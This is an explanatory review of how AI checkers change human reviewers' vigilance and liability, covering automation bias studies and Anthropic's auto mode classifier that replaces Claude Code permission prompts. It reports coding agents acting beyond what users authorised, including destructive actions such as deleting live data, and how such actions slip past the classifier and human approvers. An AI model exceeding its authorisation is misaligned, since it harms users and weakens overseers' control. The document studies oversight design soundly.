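# How adding automated AI checkers shifts vigilance and liability among human reviewers

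## What an AI checker changes, and the arithmetic of two checks

An AI checker is an automated system that judges whether a decision, an output or an action is acceptable. Hospitals, banks, insurers, social-media companies and software firms now place such checkers before, beside or after a human reviewer, whose approval, correction or refusal is supposed to decide the outcome. They expect two checks to catch more errors than one, but knowing that the checker is there can change how carefully the reviewer looks.

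Suppose a software developer is using a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. The agent proposes a command to clear out a folder of old test files. An AI checker passes the command, and an approval box appears on the screen. The developer has approved forty harmless commands since the morning and clicks yes. The folder also held the only copy of a client's records. Did the developer still read the command before approving it? If the checker and the developer both missed the error, who is responsible?

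*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "approval fatigue" to describe how people in the developer's role keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they approve. A blunter term is "rubber-stamping", which here means approving without a review that could have changed the outcome. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on coding agents comes from users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that people notice the problem than of how many errors get through.

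### Four places to put the checker

In the example, the checker comes before the person and works as a filter, so the developer sees only what it lets pass. With a checker beside the person, the person still sees every item, along with a verdict on each, as when software draws a box round a suspicious patch on an X-ray. A checker placed after the person reviews a decision the person has already made. The person then works without its verdict but knows that a check will follow. Finally, a checker can replace the person for routine items and hand over the rest.

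The checker's placement changes how a reviewer can become careless. If it filters items before the reviewer sees them, real errors become rare, and the reviewer can go a whole day without seeing one. If it gives advice during the review, the reviewer can copy its answer. If it checks the work afterwards, a mistake feels recoverable. If it handles the routine items itself, nobody looks at those, and the items left for the reviewer are no longer a representative sample of the work.

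### How attention slips

Psychologists use different terms for the problems that arise when people rely on automation. A commission error is following an automated system's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias covers both. Automation complacency is paying less attention to a task because an automated system usually handles it well. It can go on for months without visible damage, until the system makes a mistake.

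In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. They interpret the evidence as showing that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

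*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on omission errors, in which people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. In the experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events, and were told that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. The aid stayed silent on six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did somewhat better, responding correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 for the others.

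Banks have begun to worry about this too. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% picked automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer. The survey measured concern, not missed errors.

Attention also declines over a long watch when no automation is involved. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory work, and the studies that Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace from it in *The vigilance decrement*, found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they have been at the task. They may be getting worse at telling signals from noise, less willing to report them, or both. An AI checker can change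 a reviewer's job from making decisions to waiting for exceptions, which is close to what the radar operators were doing.

A good filter also makes targets rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If 50 of 1,000 items are dangerous and a filter blocks 40 of those and nothing else, it passes on 960 items, of which 10 are dangerous. The dangerous share falls from 5% to about 1%.

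Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested practising radiologists at the same prevalence, about 1%. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Evans and colleagues concede that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but it is hard to see why experts would try harder in a session they knew was an experiment.

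When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to report one, while their ability to spot one changes much less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing here", but no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift was bigger where observers learned after every item whether they had been right. Most reviewers at work get no such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

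*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that misses fell readily once observers could correct their last response, so many of the misses were probably hasty keypresses. Reviewers have no such chance to correct themselves where one click runs the command. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement in which an AI settles easy items and hands over hard ones. They first showed that the items handed over are a skewed mix. On chest X-rays, three systems that settled 90% of the images themselves still passed on between 38% and 48% of the images from the rarer class. Then 226 people sorted galaxy photographs from piles with different degrees of skew. People with the heavily skewed piles did worse on the common class, whereas the low-prevalence effect would have predicted trouble with the rare one. Pesenti and colleagues suspect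 that participants expected a more even mix and began to distrust a long run of identical answers. If so, a filter can hurt a reviewer's judgement in more than one way, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

Losing the skill to check is different from all of these. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes it from both deferring to the aid and losing track of the situation.

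### A second person

An obvious remedy is to put two people on the job. Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Automation bias and errors*, and the NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. It used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplications to simulate other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

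On average, the crews and solo performers missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed about 31% of the events (1.85 in six) independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 in six, so a second person should have made a large difference.

Instructing participants helped a little more than having them work with someone else. Those warned about both kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions from the aid, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Requiring people to verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Nothing reduced omission errors. The 2010 review's conclusion about training is therefore slightly too negative for commission errors but, on this evidence, right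 for omission errors, which matter most when people review after an automated filter.

The participants were students, and the co-pilot also had sums to do, so a trained crew might do better. However, Skitka adds that a companion study with pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias. Pairing people to reduce misses of rare targets has not worked well either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including having two people search together. The only change that helped was a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms, which in review are acceptable items flagged as errors.

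In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), teams of two who searched images one after the other found more rare targets than people working alone, whether or not the second inspector could see the first's marks. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent less time searching than first inspectors did, but those who could not see them showed no sign of slacking. The result plausibly differs from the flight experiment's because each inspector searched the images, whereas the pilot and co-pilot both relied on cues from the same machine.

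### The sum

Cymek points out that if one inspector finds 70% of defects, adding a second inspector of equal skill who works completely independently raises the total to 91%, since both would miss only 9% (30% of 30%). This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two inspectors work independently.

For an AI filter in front of a person, three numbers are enough:

- c is the checker's miss rate, the share of real errors that it lets through.
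- h0 is the person's miss rate when working alone.
- h1 is the person's miss rate on what the checker let through.

An error escapes only if the checker misses it and then the person does, so together they miss a fraction c × h1 of errors. Without the checker, the person misses a fraction h0. The checker does harm when c × h1 is greater than h0.

In the earlier example of 50 dangerous items, a person working alone who catches 70% misses 15. A checker that catches 80% and blocks what it catches leaves 10 for the person to review. If the person is as alert as before and the remaining items are no harder to catch than the rest, 3 get through. If the person has largely stopped looking and catches only 20%, 8 get through, which is still about half the original 15. A weaker checker that catches 60% leaves 20 items, and the same inattentive person misses 16 of them, one more than got through without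 a checker.

Because h1 cannot exceed 1, a blocking filter whose own miss rate is below h0 cannot increase total misses, however many of the remaining errors the person misses. The 80% checker is safe in this narrow sense, since it misses 20% and the person alone misses 30%. The 60% checker misses 40%, so it increases total misses if the person misses more than three quarters of what is left.

Real values for all three numbers are scarce. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) comes closest to providing them. Its 42 participants searched images of circuit boards for 96 defects. Some worked alone, and the rest received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked, though the experimenters had placed the marks. The marks covered 91 of the defects. Of the five the robot "missed", people working alone found 4.2 on average, and those working after the robot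 found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area of the boards, so the second group seems to have looked without taking in what it saw. The difference in defects found is uncertain, because it reaches the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test.

At face value, c was about 5% and h1 was 34%, so the combined miss rate was just under 2%, provided people left the robot's correct marks alone. People working without the robot missed about 20% of defects over the whole experiment. On these figures, inspection with the robot missed roughly a tenth as many defects, even though the reviewers themselves did worse.

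A checker used as a blocking filter does harm when its miss rate is above h0 divided by h1. Any study that measures the person's miss rate both without the checker (h0) and with it (h1) therefore gives the break-even point.

| Study | Person's miss rate before (h0) | Person's miss rate after (h1) | Filter does harm if it misses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students with a flight aid | 3% | 41% | 7% |
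| Cymek and colleagues, circuit boards | 15% | 34% | 45% |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% | 30% | 40% |

The first two rows use only the events or defects that the machine missed. The mammogram row reflects a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% with no filter involved, a far bigger drop than most filters would cause. The flight row stands out because people who perform very well alone have a lot of vigilance to lose, so even a checker that catches nine errors in ten could make overall results worse. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6% of events, just below the miss rate at which adding it would make results worse.

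### Shared blind spots

h1 can also rise with no loss of attention, if the items the checker leaves are harder to catch. Suppose that 15 of the 50 dangerous items are subtle and the person always misses them, and that the other 35 are plain and the person always catches them. The checker leaves 10 of the 50. The person catches all 10 if they are plain and misses all 10 if they are subtle, which raises h1 to 100%.

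So a high h1 does not prove that the reviewer is inattentive. Shared blind spots alone also cannot make a blocking filter harmful, because a person whose behaviour has not changed misses only items they would have missed anyway. Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of the second check, but total misses can rise above their original level only if the person's behaviour changes. In the example with 16 misses, at least one was an item the person would have caught alone.

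How much the blind spots of people and AI systems overlap depends on the task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes are specifically bad at noticing what a note leaves out. It compares this with an earlier experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as plain errors. Such a difference is useful when combining two checks, but the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of either type of mistake.

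Errors that look right are the worst case, because the same appearance gets them past every reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a lawsuit in which invented case citations passed two human checks, first by the lawyer who filed them and then by the trial court, whose order relied on them until an appeals court overturned it. A reader cannot tell an invented citation from a real one without looking it up.

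Adding reviewers does not necessarily help when they share a bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency, so adding voters increases errors when the typical voter is wrong more often than right. Stopping an item whenever any reviewer objects would avoid this, but it would also stop many more acceptable items.

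### What the sum leaves out

The product c × h1 doesn't count acceptable items that the checker wrongly blocks, so a checker that blocked everything would pass the test with a miss rate of zero. If the checker wrongly blocks 5% of the 950 acceptable items among the same 1,000 items, it stops about 48 harmless items along with 40 dangerous ones, and more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Someone has to correct these mistakes or tolerate them, and a reviewer who keeps seeing wrong warnings has some reason to start ignoring warnings.

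A single reviewer can also miss fewer errors by accepting more false alarms. In a model by Gan and Gan, reviewers who have lost their automated checker catch 21.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% at a 20% rate, with no change in skill. A miss rate is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's skill without the false-alarm rate.

The formula also assumes that the checker blocks what it catches. If the checker only advises, the person can still approve an item that it rightly flagged. If h2 is the share of rightly flagged items that the person approves, the total miss rate becomes c × h1 + (1 − c) × h2, and the guarantee for checkers that miss less than the person no longer holds.

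*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-assistance payments, shows how much this second route can matter. In its main setting, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those, so 64% are fixed through flags. When the simulation adds ordinary human review, only unflagged cases receive it. That review can catch errors the AI missed but not flagged errors that a person failed to correct, so the combined system is more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags.

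A vendor can measure c in a laboratory. The other rates depend on the people, the workload and how long the checker has been running, so a deployer has to measure them on site, by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many are caught. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms and suggest it as a routine audit.

### Who answers: the basic terms

A legal claim starts from a single error that got through, so the owner of an arrangement that cut the misses from 15 to 8 can still be sued over any of the 8. In the coding example, the possible defendants are the person who clicked, the deployer (the organisation that put the checker to use, here the employer) and the developer (in the legal sense, the organisation that built the system).

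Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The client would have to show that a reasonably careful person would have read the command, or that a reasonably careful employer would not have relied on someone approving boxes at that rate.

Product liability law holds the manufacturer or seller of a defective product responsible for the harm the defect causes. The jurisdiction and the facts determine whether software counts as a product, and whether a checker that misses some errors is defective or merely imperfect.

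Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The injured party still has to prove the harm and its cause. Much of product liability is strict, though U.S. courts often judge a product's design by a test close to negligence. An employer's liability for an employee's negligence at work is strict in a similar sense, since the employer may have to pay even when blameless.

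Negligence is difficult to apply to the final reviewer. If most competent people would miss the error after forty harmless approvals, then missing it may not have been careless, and the better claim is against whoever designed the job. But the approval is recorded under the reviewer's name, so the reviewer can end up in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

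## Coding agents: replacing permission prompts with a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission at almost every step that could do harm. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, it still asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. During 2026 Anthropic moved most of these decisions to an AI checker called auto mode. The company also published figures comparing the checker with people, which allow a rough estimate of what a person's approval adds.

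Users could already avoid the prompts in two ways. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but they then had to configure each new capability. They could also turn off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most settings. Anthropic built auto mode as a compromise between manual approval and no permission checks.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside that folder go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

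The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in employees' real work, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

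In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) does not obviously permit the agent to overwrite the code's history. The user is well placed to catch this mistake because they know what they meant.

The classifier also has less information than the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect the verdict. In the earlier example of the folder of old test files, such a classifier could not tell that the folder held a client's only records unless the user's messages or the agent's commands revealed this.

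When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the process ends. Repeated blocks therefore bring the user back in, but a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows runs without a prompt.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that the change took effect on August 14.

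Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers could still choose for themselves at that point. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before their own default changed. Its published safety figures cover only Claude Code, so the October change extends auto mode to work that those figures did not measure.

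OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option released in April in which a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. With this option, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual approval mode.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who were skipping permissions altogether, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. It said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. Auto mode is now the default, so it reaches those careful readers too. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

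### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of internal work, a higher rate than people's. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user can reject a safe plan for heading in the wrong direction.

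By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an AI checker was often no check.

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

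Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). Testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

That decline resembles the loss of vigilance that psychologists have measured since the wartime radar studies, but it might have another cause. If the command's timing was not randomized, the testers who had already answered fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them faster. Even testers who had barely started approved five out of six clearly dangerous commands.

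The classifier's false-alarm rate on real work was 0.4% in the March tests, so it does not seem to have achieved its result by refusing everything. By comparison, users turn down 3% of prompts, some no doubt for good reason.

### What a person would add

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The counts for the other combinations follow by subtraction.

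| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either refusal had been enough to stop the command, the two checks together would have stopped 943 (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). To stop those six more, all 1,053 testers would have had to keep answering prompts throughout their sessions.

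The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, or 5%. Chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall if the cases were independent of one another, so some commands were probably hard for both people and the classifier. But testers may have seen the same few commands many times, in which case one or two difficult ones could account for much of the overlap.

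In this study the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, so by the two-check formula, adding the classifier could not increase total misses. It could for a more careful developer. Suppose a developer working alone misses only 5% of dangerous commands, and the classifier misses 17%, as it did on the 52 real cases. Replacing the developer with the classifier would more than triple the misses. Having the developer check what the classifier lets through would also increase misses if the developer then missed more than about 29% of the dangerous commands that got past the classifier.

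The testers may not be representative of developers at work. They were not working in their own code, had no files to lose and knew that someone was evaluating them. They also didn't know what the original request was supposed to permit, which is the user's main advantage over the classifier. A person working on their own project might therefore catch more than 5% of the classifier's misses. The 52 real cases hint at this, because some were collected when an Anthropic employee refused the action.

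Anthropic, which ran the comparison, sells the product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. A more basic limitation is that every tester worked without the classifier. The study therefore cannot show whether adding one makes people less careful, and the figure of 943 holds only if people would have read the prompts the same way had they known a checker was there.

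### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and that came from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

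However, users chose their own mode, and they seem to choose manual review when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review is the better check. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so neither gives the rate of harm across all sessions. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the planted commands.

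### When the checks pass

An experiment on reviewing finished code comes closer to showing what people do after an automated check passes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated tests did not catch. These were ordinary software tests, not an AI checker, and the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

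Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In all but six tasks, they did something beyond running the required tests, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. When these extra checks were generic, most could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds, and only someone who tried a refund or read the relevant lines would have noticed.

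Roughly half of these reviews could not have changed the outcome, so they were rubber-stamping in effect even though the reviewers were busy. Time spent was a more informative measure of attention than counts of clicks or comments. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best. Results also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had learned how their earlier solutions did. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the improvement is also consistent with reviewers needing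 to find out what they missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not have anyone review the same defects without tests. Their study therefore shows that people often miss errors after a check passes, but not how many they would have missed without the check.

### Teams that made human review optional

Software teams traditionally have a colleague review each pull request before it is merged into the shared code. Some have now let an AI tool's approval authorise the merge. Anthropic's study could not measure how people change once the checker is in place, but there is anecdotal evidence about it.

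Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* is a developer's account of a client team that adopted this rule. To limit the risk, the team agreed that everyone would still be notified of every pull request and that a person would always review changes to data models and to the interfaces between programs. For other significant changes, the author would decide whether to wait for a colleague's review. The team also agreed that it needed better automated tests.

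A couple of months later, the same developer reported in Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* that most of the norms had lapsed within a few weeks. People stopped sharing their pull requests and asking for reviewers, even on the riskier changes. Testing work stayed a low priority. The developer blames pressure to deliver, which seldom leaves a team time for anything optional.

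By this account, the AI tool was good at finding bugs but did not suggest better ways to do the work, and team members lost track of what the others were building. The posts give no count of errors before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the code became worse. The developer has since moved to a smaller team that works in one place, where optional review has been more manageable.

The software company Intercom gives a more positive account of its own system in *AI is approving our pull requests*. AI evaluates 60% of pull requests and fully approves 19.2% of the total, or about a third of those it evaluates. It refuses large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who releases a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. The tool enforces the size limit however busy people are, whereas the other team's norms depended on people remembering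 and choosing to follow them. That may explain some of the difference, though a company writing about its own system is likely to present it favourably.

### Showing the consequence

Perhaps people approve dangerous commands because the prompt shows them too little. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with the raw invoice data. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the file contains more than the totals.

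*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the approval prompt on such cases. Each of 80 volunteers used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
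| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The participant had to decide whether this was allowed.

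Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points more than the log did, but this further gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

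Even with the short description, participants in this experiment approved a smaller share of unsafe requests than testers in Anthropic's study, who approved 86% of the planted commands. But the tasks differed, and half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command per session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main problem when violations are rare, so approval rates for unsafe requests would probably be higher in a workplace.

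Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take a developer 55 minutes. Detailed approval is practical only if few requests reach the person, and an AI checker can reduce the number that do. In one illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the automated reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of them, leaving three for the user to deal with.

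But the reviewer had already stopped those three requests. A clearer prompt cannot help a person catch what the checker wrongly allows, because no prompt appears. A checker that can report uncertainty would reduce this problem. The data-tracing software in Hossain and colleagues' system could return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation". In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for 6 of the other 13. Sending "unknown" cases to a person and pointing out the missing evidence would focus human attention where the checker is weakest.

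### Whether to rescue the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval prompts fail for a more basic reason than bad design: "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a goal and check the agent's actions for safety at the same time, while the agent produces more material than anyone can read. As the agent does more of the work, the user understands less of it and becomes less able to step in when something goes wrong.

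They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later systems on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely. In Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of all prompts and testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones, so approval hardly distinguishes safe commands from dangerous ones.

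Mitchell and colleagues propose supporting the human reviewer. Agents could group related actions so that a user reviews them together, or ask what evidence would change the user's mind. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and plant known errors to see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks, but only for properties that require no judgement. Auto mode goes further, since its classifier judges whether the user's words amount to permission.

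Anthropic does not address the paper, but its data suggest a reply. If people approve six out of seven clearly dangerous commands, their review of single commands provides little oversight, and a better checker should replace it. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people still engage with them. Mitchell and colleagues would accept part of this argument, because they also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it.

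They would disagree about what happens over the following months. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people who no longer see individual commands will gradually become worse at judging plans as well. Anthropic's published data cannot settle this, because they contain a single rejection rate for plans and do not follow users over time. A useful test would randomly assign people to long-term use of auto mode or to approving each command, then plant flawed plans in both groups' work. On single commands, the evidence already favours the classifier over a typical person clicking through prompts, but not over a careful person working on something important.

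People remain responsible for what coding agents do, even when a classifier has replaced their permission prompts. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman says in Vorwerck's account, and Intercom likewise holds the engineer who releases a change accountable for it. In auto mode, however, the user does not approve the command that does the damage, so a claim that the user was careless would presumably have to be about leaving auto mode on for that task. The user may not have made that decision. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees.

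## Experiments with teachers, fact-checkers and safety raters

Measuring how a checker changes people's care requires comparing people who see an AI's judgement with people who do the same task without it. Anthropic's study could not measure this effect, but researchers have recently run such comparisons with fact-checkers, safety raters and law students. In two other experiments, with teachers and online workers, everyone saw a judgement, and the researchers varied only its label or the work involved in rejecting it. Those two experiments cannot measure the effect of adding AI, but they help explain why people let a wrong answer stand. In all of these studies, people saw the judgement before deciding, whereas tennis umpires make their calls first and a machine can then overturn them.

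### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were correct. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

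A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is their headline figure. When the mark was too lenient, teachers were 1.93 points off under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lenient estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

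The label had a smaller effect than the headline suggests. Teachers were still almost 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, even though they had a list that revealed the answer. Because nobody in the experiment marked the work from scratch, some of the 1.4 points may be deference to any earlier mark, and some may be disagreement about what four correct answers are worth.

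Megalokonomou explains the deference to a harsh machine in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for nearly three quarters of the harsh-mark effect. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly be justifications for their marks. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even in the harsh case, so it is hard to see how its perceived competence could explain the extra deference.

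The AI label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these subgroup estimates are uncertain enough that the differences between groups may not be real.

### The cost of objecting

Another experiment links enthusiasm for technology to missed errors, though it measured attitudes to AI directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. After three opening tables, each worker checked seven that counted towards the results, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

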